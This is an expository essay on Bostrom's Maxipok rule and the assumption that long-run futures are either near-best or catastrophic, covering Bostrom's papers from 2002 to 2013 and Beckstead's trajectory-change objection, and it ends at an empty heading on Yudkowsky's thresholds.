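# The Maxipok principle and the assumption that the long-run future will be either near-best or catastrophic

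## The rule and the claim about future value behind it

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who want to do good on the largest scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in his paper *Existential Risks* (2002). The name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", and Bostrom counted an outcome as OK if humanity escapes existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

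Bostrom put the rule forward as "a prima facie suggestion, rather than a principle of absolute validity". A year later, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom went further and told utilitarians that they could simplify their creed to "Minimize existential risk!" Critics have mostly focused on this stronger reading. The fullest critique is William MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. It centres on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value.

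The rule needs some such assumption because it counts every outcome above a threshold as OK and gives no weight to how far above the threshold an outcome lies. Bostrom described it as "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that settles for any outcome that is good enough. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero (Bostrom's example is a collapse of the physical vacuum that started in a distant galaxy a billion years ago), so the worst case of every action is catastrophe. Maximin would therefore recommend whatever is most pleasant if catastrophe is coming, which Bostrom took to mean throwing a party, whereas Maxipok recommends whatever most raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

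### What the terms cover

The *impartial good* is the good of everyone, counted without favour to oneself, one's family, one's country or, in this debate, one's own century. Maxipok is a rule for those pursuing this good, as a foundation may well be when it decides how to spend a billion dollars for humanity's benefit. It has no bearing on how a parent decides to spend an evening with a child, because the parent is not usually pursuing the impartial good.

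Most people who debate Maxipok accept some form of *longtermism*, the view that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks today. Maxipok is one answer to how to do that. MacAskill and Assadi reject it but still accept longtermism.

The term *existential catastrophe* covers more than human extinction. On Bostrom's account, it would include an intolerant world government, founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that nobody ever overthrows and that permits only a small part of the good humanity could otherwise have achieved. Billions of people might go on living under it. Bostrom called a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade extremely horrible, but he did not count it as an existential catastrophe, since humanity could eventually recover.

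Human extinction is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe either. The definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential, and that potential would survive if our species disappeared but left successors who carried on what was valuable.

The word "drastic" is harder to define. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the 2026 paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. On that reading, a future that achieves half of what was possible is still an OK outcome, although the loss is great.

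The last term is *expected value*: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action A,

EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome if someone takes the action, and V(o) is its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet is worth 0, staying dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So take it.

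The entry then changes the numbers to 2, 4 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the better choice is to leave it. The choice changes because the middle outcome, which was halfway between the worst and the best, is now only a third of the way up. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so taking it is better only if the middle outcome is more than 40% of the way from the worst to the best.

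A walker who ignores all this and follows the rule "maximize the probability of staying dry" takes the umbrella both times, and is wrong the second time. Maxipok has the same structure as the walker's rule.

### Three imagined futures

Suppose the long-run future could go in one of three ways, worth 0, 50 and 100. The future worth 0 is an existential catastrophe, and the one worth 100 is as good as anything we could feasibly reach. In the future worth 50, civilization survives and never falls under a tyranny of the kind described above, but it permanently achieves only half of what it might have. The values 0 and 100 are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching the whole scale never changes which action has the highest expected value. But the position of the middle future between them is a substantive claim.

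If the only possible futures are a catastrophe worth 0 and a near-best future worth 100, an action's expected value is 100 times the probability of avoiding catastrophe. An action that leaves an 80% chance of avoiding it has an expected value of 80, and one that leaves an 82% chance has an expected value of 82. Maxipok, which ranks actions by their chance of an OK outcome, therefore always gives the same ranking as expected value.

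The table compares four actions with the middle future included again. *Stand by* changes nothing. *Guard* lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points and splits them equally between the two non-catastrophic futures. *Improve* leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged but moves ten points of probability from the middle future to the best one. *Clamp down* halves the chance of catastrophe but makes the best future unlikely. The last two columns show the expected values if the middle future is worth 90 or 5 instead of 50.

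| Action | Chance of worst (0) | Chance of middle | Chance of best (100) | EV, middle = 50 | EV, middle = 90 | EV, middle = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60 | 76 | 42 |
| Guard | 18% | 41% | 41% | 61.5 | 77.9 | 43.05 |
| Improve | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65 | 77 | 51.5 |
| Clamp down | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50 | 82 | 14 |

If the middle future is worth 50, a follower of Maxipok picks Clamp down because it gives a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But Clamp down has the lowest expected value of the four actions, lower even than doing nothing. Improve has the highest expected value, but Maxipok ranks it no higher than doing nothing because the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%.

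If the middle future is worth 90, the rule and the expected-value calculation nearly agree. Clamp down ranks first on both the chance of an OK outcome and expected value, Guard ranks second, and Improve and standing by differ by only one point. The rule and the calculation also agree if the middle future is worth 5. A surviving civilization that achieves a twentieth of what it could have is also a catastrophe on any ordinary reading of "drastic", so only the best outcome counts as OK. Improve gives the highest chance of that outcome and the highest expected value, and the other three actions rank in the same order on both measures. The assumption that futures are either near-best or catastrophic matters because, when it holds, the rule and the calculation pick roughly the same actions.

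Keeping the middle future's value at 50 but calling it a catastrophe, because it loses half of everything, does not rescue the rule. The new definition works for the four actions in the table, but fails for a fifth that moves fifteen percentage points of probability from the worst future to the middle one. This action has an expected value of 67.5, higher than any of the others, yet under the new definition it achieves nothing because the chance of the best future has not changed. The redefinition makes the rule ignore shifts between the worst and middle futures instead of shifts between the middle and best ones.

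Maxipok goes wrong only if a middle future is possible and people can change the share of surviving civilizations that end up in it. Suppose that half of all surviving civilizations end up at 50 and half at 100, and that nobody can change the split. Survival is then worth 75 on average, and the expected value of any action is 75 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Improve and Clamp down are unavailable. Stand by has an expected value of 60 and Guard 61.5, as in the table, so the two rankings agree again.

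MacAskill and Assadi give a less abstract case called Strong World Government. In it, we suppose that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and that the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and forming it has an expected value of 95, yet Maxipok favours forming it.

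Futures worth 95 and 100 look like members of one cluster, far from the middle of the scale, yet the rule still gives the wrong answer here. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds only about one unit of expected value, which is less than the loss of five units in every surviving future. (If the risk of extinction had been above 5%, the government would have been the better choice.) Two loose clusters are therefore not enough to justify Maxipok. Differences in value within the upper cluster must also be small compared with the reductions in risk actually available, and how small depends on the decision.

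### Three questions that need separate answers

Someone can believe that possible futures form two clusters by value without having any opinion about what to do. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay posted on the web forum LessWrong, sketches one version of this belief. It gives reasonable probability to futures of near-zero value, and to "great futures" that are all about as good as one another and far better than almost anything else. Some futures are merely "fine" or "bad", but their value is small beside that of the great ones, and only a little probability falls on outcomes worth a sizeable fraction of the best. The reasoning is that a great future depends on getting a long run of decisions right. This would almost never happen by luck, but a process good enough to get most of the decisions right would probably get nearly all of them right. The essay presents this picture tentatively, as a cartoon.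 It also includes a small probability of "hellish" futures, which are far worse than extinction and can't be placed on a scale from 0 to 100.

Whether anyone can permanently shift value among non-catastrophic futures is a separate question from whether futures cluster. Even if futures were spread evenly from 0 to 100, Maxipok would still be right if every attempt to move the world from 50 towards 100 faded over the centuries. *Beyond Maxipok* explains the rule on this basis, separately from its sketch of the clusters. On this account, we mostly cannot foresee the effects of our actions past a certain point, perhaps a thousand years from now and perhaps much sooner. The exceptions are states that the world stays in once it enters them, most clearly extinction. If nothing else we do has a predictable lasting effect, people who care about the far future can at least try to avoid catastrophe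 until that point. Forethought also treats permanence as a separate objection, which even people who reject the two clusters must answer. Improve therefore belongs in the table only if there are middling futures worth moving away from and some lasting way to do so.

Another question is whether a simple rule beats case-by-case calculation. The four actions came with exact probabilities, which nobody choosing between real policies has. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* objected to the phrase "if Maxipok is false", arguing that a heuristic cannot be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the other heuristics people might have adopted. This question is separate from the other two. The same commenter roughly accepts Dichotomy but has argued against adopting Maxipok across the board, because other heuristics may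 be more effective. Practical considerations can also favour Maxipok. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making procedure, to fix in place for good. A rule that rivals can agree on may be worth following even where a perfect calculation would give a different answer.

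## 2002 to 2013: how Bostrom argued for the rule

### Parfit's three outcomes

The idea behind Maxipok is older than the rule. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but not on which difference is greater. Parfit believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

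His reason was the amount of time still to come. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of people survive and their descendants rebuild, the war is a terrible interruption in a history that has barely started. If nobody survives, all the rest of that history is gone. Parfit compared the whole possible history to a day, of which civilization has so far used a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion works out at 0.43 seconds.)

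Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to extinction because it prevents a vast amount of happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would object because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. The comparison therefore does not depend on the number of future people, but it does assume that the survivors of the 99% war would have a worthwhile future. Parfit did not go on to ask how much better one such future might be than another.

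### The 2002 paper

Bostrom, who was at Yale when *Existential Risks* appeared in March 2002, wanted to survey all the ways everyone could die, whereas Parfit had needed only one. He began by sorting risks by scope, which is personal, local or global, and by intensity, which is endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

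Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four kinds, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A *bang* is a relatively sudden extinction. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization drifts irrevocably towards a state in which the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

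In this paper, the case for Maxipok is that a substantial probability of an enormous loss makes reducing that probability a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and said that his best estimate might be considerably higher, though he called this a subjective opinion. He added that even at about 1%, the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

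Bostrom also gave reasons to expect the world to neglect existential risks. People have learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and dangerous animals by trial and error, which is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Protection is also a global public good. A country that pays for it shares the benefit with every other country and all later generations, so each country has an incentive to pay too little. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

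Bostrom was not arguing for stopping technology, since a civilization that never develops advanced technology has, by the paper's definitions, suffered a crunch. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for instance, come before new biological weapons. This advice covers the order in which technologies arrive but not how much would be lost by slowing them all down, a question Bostrom answered in his 2003 paper.

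### Counting the cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* opens with the image of suns lighting and heating empty rooms. Bostrom argued that for every year the energy of the stars goes unused, people who might have used it to live good lives do not exist, and he estimated how many.

He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. Using technologies that engineers have already sketched, a civilization might extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from the resources around each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a computer that simulates a brain in enough detail has the experiences that the brain would have, the number of minds the supercluster could run at once is

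10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of these minds lives for a century, delaying colonization of the supercluster by a century means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century contains about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom gave as roughly 10²⁹.

A second estimate is for readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind. If each star supports ten billion biological humans, the supercluster holds 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay means about 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom rejected an even larger published figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumed that a civilization could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He wanted a lower bound, and said that the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they were huge.

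Bostrom raised the conclusion that utilitarians should hurry colonization, but rejected it because it leaves out the chance that colonization never happens. The conclusion seems obvious if bringing colonization forward by one second adds 10²⁹ lives, since hardly any other good deed would then compare with slightly speeding up economic growth.

The comparison is easiest to follow with a few symbols. Let P be the probability that civilization survives to colonize, v the value it then produces in each year, T the number of years available, and d the delay before it starts. The expected value of the future is

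EV = P × v × (T − d).

Galaxies last for billions of years, so let T be one billion years. A ten-year delay then loses 10⁻⁸ of the future. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 to P. If survival was otherwise nearly certain, that is worth one hundredth of the future, or 10 million years. If survival was less certain, the cut is worth a longer delay, because each year of delay loses less in expectation. For example, if P is 75%, in line with the 25% floor on risk from 2002, raising it to 76% is worth a delay of up to 13 million years. Bostrom put the figure at "over 10 million years".

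The number of lives per second cancels out because it is part of v, which multiplies both sides of the comparison, so the result is the same with thirty trillion lives a second or 10²⁹. The result depends on the ratio between the length of the future and any delay that people today could realistically cause, which would be years or decades. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than about a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

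### Who has to accept it

The 2003 argument applies to many theories of value besides utilitarianism, but not to all of them. Bostrom said that a theory must be aggregative, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy, and that it must not discount the future merely for being later. He thought both conditions could be relaxed slightly. For example, a theory might value diversity, which increases more and more slowly as the population grows. The loss would still be enormous as long as some significant part of the good kept increasing with the number of people.

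The comparison between safety and speed depends heavily on not discounting the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 1%, so a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of only about a year, instead of 10 million years. Most philosophers who discuss these questions reject such discounting, and Bostrom noted that utilitarians commonly do. But the 10-million-year figure holds only if the correct rate is almost exactly zero, because even a tiny annual rate compounds over such spans. A constant chance of extinction in every future year would have the same effect by shortening the expected future.

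The *person-affecting* view is a harder case. It holds that our obligations are to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and that it is no loss to anyone if other possible people never exist. Bostrom considered two versions of the situation.

Bostrom first supposed that nobody now alive will live to see the stars colonized. Sudden extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, the world population he used in 2003. Losing those 240 billion years of life would be dreadful, but he placed the loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should regard existential risk as very important but still check whether money would do more good elsewhere.

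Some people alive today might survive into that era if medicine finds a way to halt ageing. Bostrom argued that the record of technological forecasting is too poor for anyone to put their chance below 1%. Those people might live for billions of subjective years with far greater mental powers. If such a life keeps gaining in value as it grows longer and richer, even a small chance of it has astronomical value. Both extinction and death from old age would destroy that chance, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh safety against speed. A total utilitarian, who also counts possible people, should always choose safety when the two conflict.

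The figures in the two papers show how far apart these positions are. In 2002 Bostrom put worldwide deaths at 150,000 a day. With six billion people alive, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction saves 60 million of them in expectation, as many as die in 400 days. If faster progress would end ageing sooner, that cut justifies about 13 months of delay on a simple count of present lives, and 10 million years for a total utilitarian. The disagreement comes entirely from whose lives count, so a better estimate of the number of stars would not settle it.

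### The 2013 restatement

Bostrom (2013) gave the idea its standard form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He quoted Parfit's comparison and narrowed his 2002 definition of existential risk by requiring that the extinction be *premature* and that the lost potential be for *desirable* development. The word "premature" excludes a civilization that ends because the universe has run out of usable energy. In 2002 he had remarked that such an ending might be the best we can hope for.

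The paper also replaced the four kinds of disaster with four classes, defined by whether humanity reaches *technological maturity*, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilization may collapse and fail to recover, collapse again and again, or level off.
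- *Flawed realization*: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

A world with advanced technology but no conscious beings left would belong to the third class, because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

The new estimates of what is at stake start close to home. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years between them. At 100 years a life, that is 10¹⁶ lives, with no space travel and no simulated minds. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Cutting existential risk by that much therefore saves, in expectation,

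10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. Bostrom gave two further lower bounds, for a civilization that spreads through the reachable universe: 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life if most minds run on computers. The table converts them to lives of 100 years and applies the same small cut in risk.

| The future | Lives | Expected lives from cutting risk by a millionth of a point |
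|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Simulated minds across the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

The top row is the most persuasive because it requires the fewest assumptions. But it still depends on the assumptions that a civilization which escapes one danger will last the full billion years, and that someone can tell an action that lowers risk by a hundred-millionth from one that raises it by the same amount. Nobody can measure a change that small. The calculation shows how valuable such a reduction would be, but not whether any particular grant or law achieves it.

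### The limits Bostrom set

Bostrom published the rule with more reservations than its critics tend to mention. He introduced it as "at best" a rule of thumb because, he said, there are clearly moral objectives other than preventing global disaster. He kept that wording in 2013, and later defenders of the rule have relied on it. He addressed his claim about priorities one to four to utilitarians, and said that mixed ethical views, which add other criteria to the utilitarian one, might or might not lead to the same conclusion.

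Bostrom wanted the rule to help people set priorities. In 2002 he worried that people who set out to do good spend their efforts on "feel-good projects". Existential risks cause no suffering until they strike, so working on them offers little of the warm feeling that draws donors, and a blunt reminder might correct for that. In the 2013 version he made the condition explicit, writing that altruists would do well to concentrate on reducing existential risk if this does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives. A reader who doubts that it does that much more good can still accept the rest of the paper.

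Nor is Maxipok an especially cautious rule, although it sounds like one. Because it looks only at the probability of catastrophe, it can favour a gamble that maximin would forbid. (Economists also use "maximin" for John Rawls's principle of arranging society to benefit its worst-off members, and Bostrom noted that his objection does not necessarily touch that.)

Even with these reservations, Bostrom thought the rule could justify military force. In the same paper, he imagined a country that insists on developing self-replicating nanotechnology before anyone has a defence against it. If persuasion and pressure failed, and inaction would probably lead to existential catastrophe, he thought other countries would have a duty to strike first, despite the ordinary prohibition on violating another state's sovereignty. He wanted them to use no more force than necessary and perhaps to compensate the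 population afterwards.

### What the argument does not compare

In terms of the formula EV = P × v × (T − d), Bostrom argued in 2003 that raising P, the probability of survival, matters far more than reducing d, the delay before space colonization. He held the other terms fixed, including v, the value that a surviving civilization produces each year.

When P is 75%, a one-point cut in risk raises the expected value of the future by one part in 75, or 1.33%. If v can also change, a permanent improvement of 1.33% in v raises the expected value by the same amount, and is also worth a delay of 13 million years. The length of the future multiplies both gains equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The same is true of the 2013 figures. If 10¹⁶ people are going to live, making each of their lives better by one part in a hundred million is worth as much as adding 10⁸ lives of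 the original quality. Astronomical numbers are therefore a strong reason to care about the far future, but not a reason to care about survival more than quality.

Bostrom's 2003 argument counted the expected number of worthwhile lives, and assumed only that a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could make lives at least minimally worth living. That assumption is enough to show that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up colonization, but far too weak to show that it matters more than improving the quality of the future. Counting worthwhile lives makes this gap easy to miss, because a life counts the same whether it is barely worth living or extremely good. Parfit had insisted in his discussion of population that, on a view that adds up value, the total depends on both the number of lives and how much each is worth living. Two civilizations with equal populations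 and lifespans can therefore differ enormously in value.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. It includes flawed realization, so work to prevent a permanent tyranny or a mature civilization without consciousness already falls under Maxipok. Maxipok does not cover improvements to a future that would already be better than dismal. MacAskill and Assadi question this boundary in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They see no obvious reason to include only the drastic catastrophes once those short of extinction count.

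In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom described a borderline case, a future in which minds can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Some, the "hobbyists", spend part of what they have on things that are valuable but unproductive, as play might be. The others put everything into growth. If nobody enforces property rights, the hobbyists may die out. If enforcement is nearly perfect, they keep what they own, but their share of all resources keeps shrinking. Bostrom said the second outcome "may or may not qualify as a whimper", depending on how much potential is lost. Suppose the hobbyists' share settles at 30%, and only what they do has value. If that counts as a catastrophe, preventing it matters as much under Maxipok as preventing extinction. If it does not, a reform that raised the share to 60% would count for nothing under Maxipok, even though it would double the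 value of the entire future.

The closest thing to a reply in these papers is a 2013 argument about moral uncertainty. Bostrom suggested that our present ideas about what is valuable may be badly confused, so it would be sensible to keep humanity's options open by making sure that there will be future people with great powers and a propensity to use them wisely. Those people could correct a mediocre civilization but not extinction. This is a reason to put survival first, but only if later generations are both able and inclined to make the correction. People today might be able to make those generations wiser without changing the chance of survival much.

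Getting from "safety beats speed" to Maxipok therefore requires the further premise that a given amount of money or effort raises the expected value of the future more through P than through v. The astronomical numbers cannot establish this premise, because they multiply the gains from both. It needs evidence about which futures are likely and what people can do about them, and Nick Beckstead based his 2013 objection on the lack of such evidence.

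## 2013: Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that the far future matters enormously, but disagreed about what follows from that. In his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how we affect the path our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years. Bostrom commented on the early work, and MacAskill, who would co-write the 2026 critique of Maxipok, read every chapter. On 27 May 2013 Beckstead posted a short essay online that used one part of the dissertation to challenge Bostrom directly.

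### The fifth step

The essay sets out Bostrom's reasoning, which Beckstead called the astronomical waste argument, in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically large.
2. If so, the future has astronomically great expected value.
3. If the future has that much expected value, nothing matters more than making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of the things we do can lower existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
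5. If nothing matters more than that potential, and we can lower existential risk in this way, then the best action depends mainly on how each action affects existential risk.
6. So the best action depends mainly on how each action affects existential risk.

Beckstead did not accept step 5, which holds only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to improve humanity's prospects. He found it plausible that reducing risk mattered more than helping people now or speeding up development, but that comparison left out other ways of making the whole future permanently better.

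Beckstead put numbers on these comparisons in his dissertation. He assumed at least a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion. The expected future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries, which he judged at least a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well. Speeding up progress would gain decades at best. But a lasting change in values or social norms that made the future one millionth better would also be worth 10,000 years. He thought some such changes could make the future a thousandth or even a hundredth better or worse.

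He granted that preventing extinction would be far better than improving the future by a millionth. But a bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, since it may be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it. Suppose a surviving civilization is worth 100 and a foundation can afford one of two projects. One lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, which adds 0.01. The other has a one in 50 chance of making the future permanently 1% better, which adds 0.02, or slightly less after allowing for the chance that nobody survives to benefit. The foundation should therefore fund the second project, even though extinction would destroy a hundred times as much value as the improvement would add.

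Beckstead therefore rewrote the last three steps to refer to humanity's *development trajectory* instead of existential risk. In his version, some of our actions change the trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount, and which action is best depends mainly on how each one changes it. The new step 4 is easier to accept than the old one, because preventing an existential catastrophe is one way to change the trajectory. Beckstead admitted that the new argument was less focused.

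### Three kinds of benefit

Beckstead used "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds, including how rich and happy people are at each time, what technologies they have and how well things are going overall. He suggested picturing it as a set of graphs with time along the bottom. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* later gave the idea a mathematical form, using a single curve for the value of humanity at each moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing the trajectory is the area between the old curve and the new one.

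Beckstead used the trajectory to separate three kinds of benefit. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The *proximate benefits* are the fairly predictable short-run ones, chiefly the child's better life. The cure may also *speed up development*, because the child becomes a more productive adult and the country moves slightly faster along its existing path. A *trajectory change* alters the path itself. Edison's light bulb mainly brought proximate benefits and faster development, since someone else would have invented it later. The US Constitution changed the trajectory, because its framers could easily have written a different document and later generations have found it hard to amend.

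Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, and the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin as a much smaller one. The EA Forum's reference entry *Trajectory change* also defines the term broadly, as any persistent change to total value throughout the long-term future. Other works, such as *Past and future trajectory changes*, use the term only for changes that do not work by preventing catastrophe.

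Smaller trajectory changes matter only if they last. Social scientists speak of *path dependence* when an accident of history becomes hard to reverse. For example, the QWERTY keyboard happened to suit early typewriters, and so many people learned it that switching is now more trouble than it is worth. Beckstead was interested in effects that persist much longer. He accepted that future people could normally solve any problem we could solve for them. But their values might have changed so that they no longer saw a problem, or an arrangement might have become so entrenched that replacing it would not be worth the effort.

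In a later essay, Beckstead pointed out that improving the future's quality can matter even on a person-affecting view. In an example he borrowed from Parfit, a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves people much worse off for many centuries afterwards. Most people think the community should have conserved its resources, and by Beckstead's reasoning the case for conserving grows in proportion to the number of people affected. Someone who is indifferent to whether future generations exist can therefore still think it overwhelmingly important that they live well if they do exist.

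### Broad and targeted strategies

Many of the people who cited Bostrom in 2013 favoured targeted work against particular dangers, such as stopping an asteroid. Beckstead thought that his own version of the argument favoured broader strategies, such as improving education, science, parenting or the political system. Researchers can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but the possible smaller trajectory changes are too numerous and too hard to foresee for that approach. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Anyone could see that the framing of the US Constitution mattered, but few could have said in advance which clauses to push for. Beckstead's general advice was that the worse you are at predicting something, the less your plans should depend on specific predictions about it.

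But unpredictability also counts against broad strategies, because if nobody can tell what a change will lead to, nobody can tell whether it will do good. The case for better schools also has to assume that well-educated people tend to handle new problems better, whatever those turn out to be. Beckstead held something like this view. When Muehlhauser (2013) asked him in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* how to make progress on such questions, Beckstead suggested studying how civilization had coped with unprecedented challenges in the past. He expected the outcome to depend on how well people could cooperate, how intelligent and well informed they were, and how good their tools and motives were. He did not claim to have settled the matter. Targeted plans often have many speculative steps, while broad ones rely on guesses about the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds.

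In the dissertation, Beckstead roughly estimated how large those ripple effects might be. He supposed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If faster development carried humanity through the period in 99 years instead of 100, the danger would fall by a hundredth. The chance of extinction would fall by 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸, which adds 100 expected years of civilization to a future of 10 billion years. This reduction in risk would be worth about a hundred times as much as the year gained. Beckstead conceded that someone could make a similar calculation in which faster development raised the risk, but he doubted that the two effects would cancel out.

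### Bostrom's e-mail

Beckstead sent Bostrom the essay before posting it, and Bostrom replied with an e-mail that he suggested publishing alongside it. Bostrom wrote, among other things, that Maxipok does not favour direct methods such as asteroid defence, and that whether direct or indirect means reduce existential risk best is "an altogether separate question". The nuclear calculation supports him, because the gain comes entirely from a lower chance of extinction and a follower of Maxipok would count all of it. Beckstead added a note to the essay acknowledging that Bostrom saw the rule as neutral on this. Beckstead's case for broad strategies therefore challenges what many of Maxipok's followers were doing, but it challenges the rule itself only where the benefits come from something other than lower existential risk.

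Bostrom's main complaint was about usefulness. He wrote that you can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until you arrive at something like "do what is best". In his view, an analytic philosopher could stop there, "having achieved perfect sterility", but finding a fruitful principle requires looking at the world as well as at our concepts.

The complaint is only partly fair to Beckstead, whose principle is much more specific than "do what is best". It ranks lasting effects above proximate benefits and faster development, which most charities and governments do not. But it is harder to apply than Maxipok. Both principles require estimating how an action changes the chance of catastrophe, which is already difficult, and Beckstead's also requires estimating how the action changes the quality of every future that avoids catastrophe.

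Bostrom next observed that the concept of existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes, since it covers permanent lock-in to a "radically suboptimal state". Beckstead knew this, but had written in his dissertation that he saw no clear reason to think drastic losses deserve more attention than smaller ones, which may be much easier to prevent.

Bostrom then wrote that the concept of existential risk, and therefore Maxipok, is more useful the more sharply the likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad ones. If a wide range of scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are, the concept is less useful and "one would then have to resort to a more complicated calculation".

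Bostrom gave two reasons for expecting a sharp division. The first was that extinction is "quite dichotomous", because humanity either dies out or does not. This separates extinction from survival, but implies nothing about how surviving civilizations differ from one another. The second was that "there is also a thought" that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the optimal track over time. If true, this would fill that gap, but Bostrom gave it only half a sentence, offered no argument for it, and did not quite assert it.

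Bostrom also conceded that a more careful analysis would include effects that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out. He thought it obviously important to reduce the chance of outcomes worse than nothing at all. In some scenarios, global values and the ability to coordinate might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. How much this matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what is good. Bostrom therefore thought that people with different views might agree on building a civilization that could be trusted to resolve such questions well where they have answers, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they do not.

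Beckstead agreed that the key question was whether advanced civilizations could settle into many different states or would naturally converge on something close to the best. But he thought that unless we can be highly confident of convergence, the astronomical waste argument alone does not justify confidence that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

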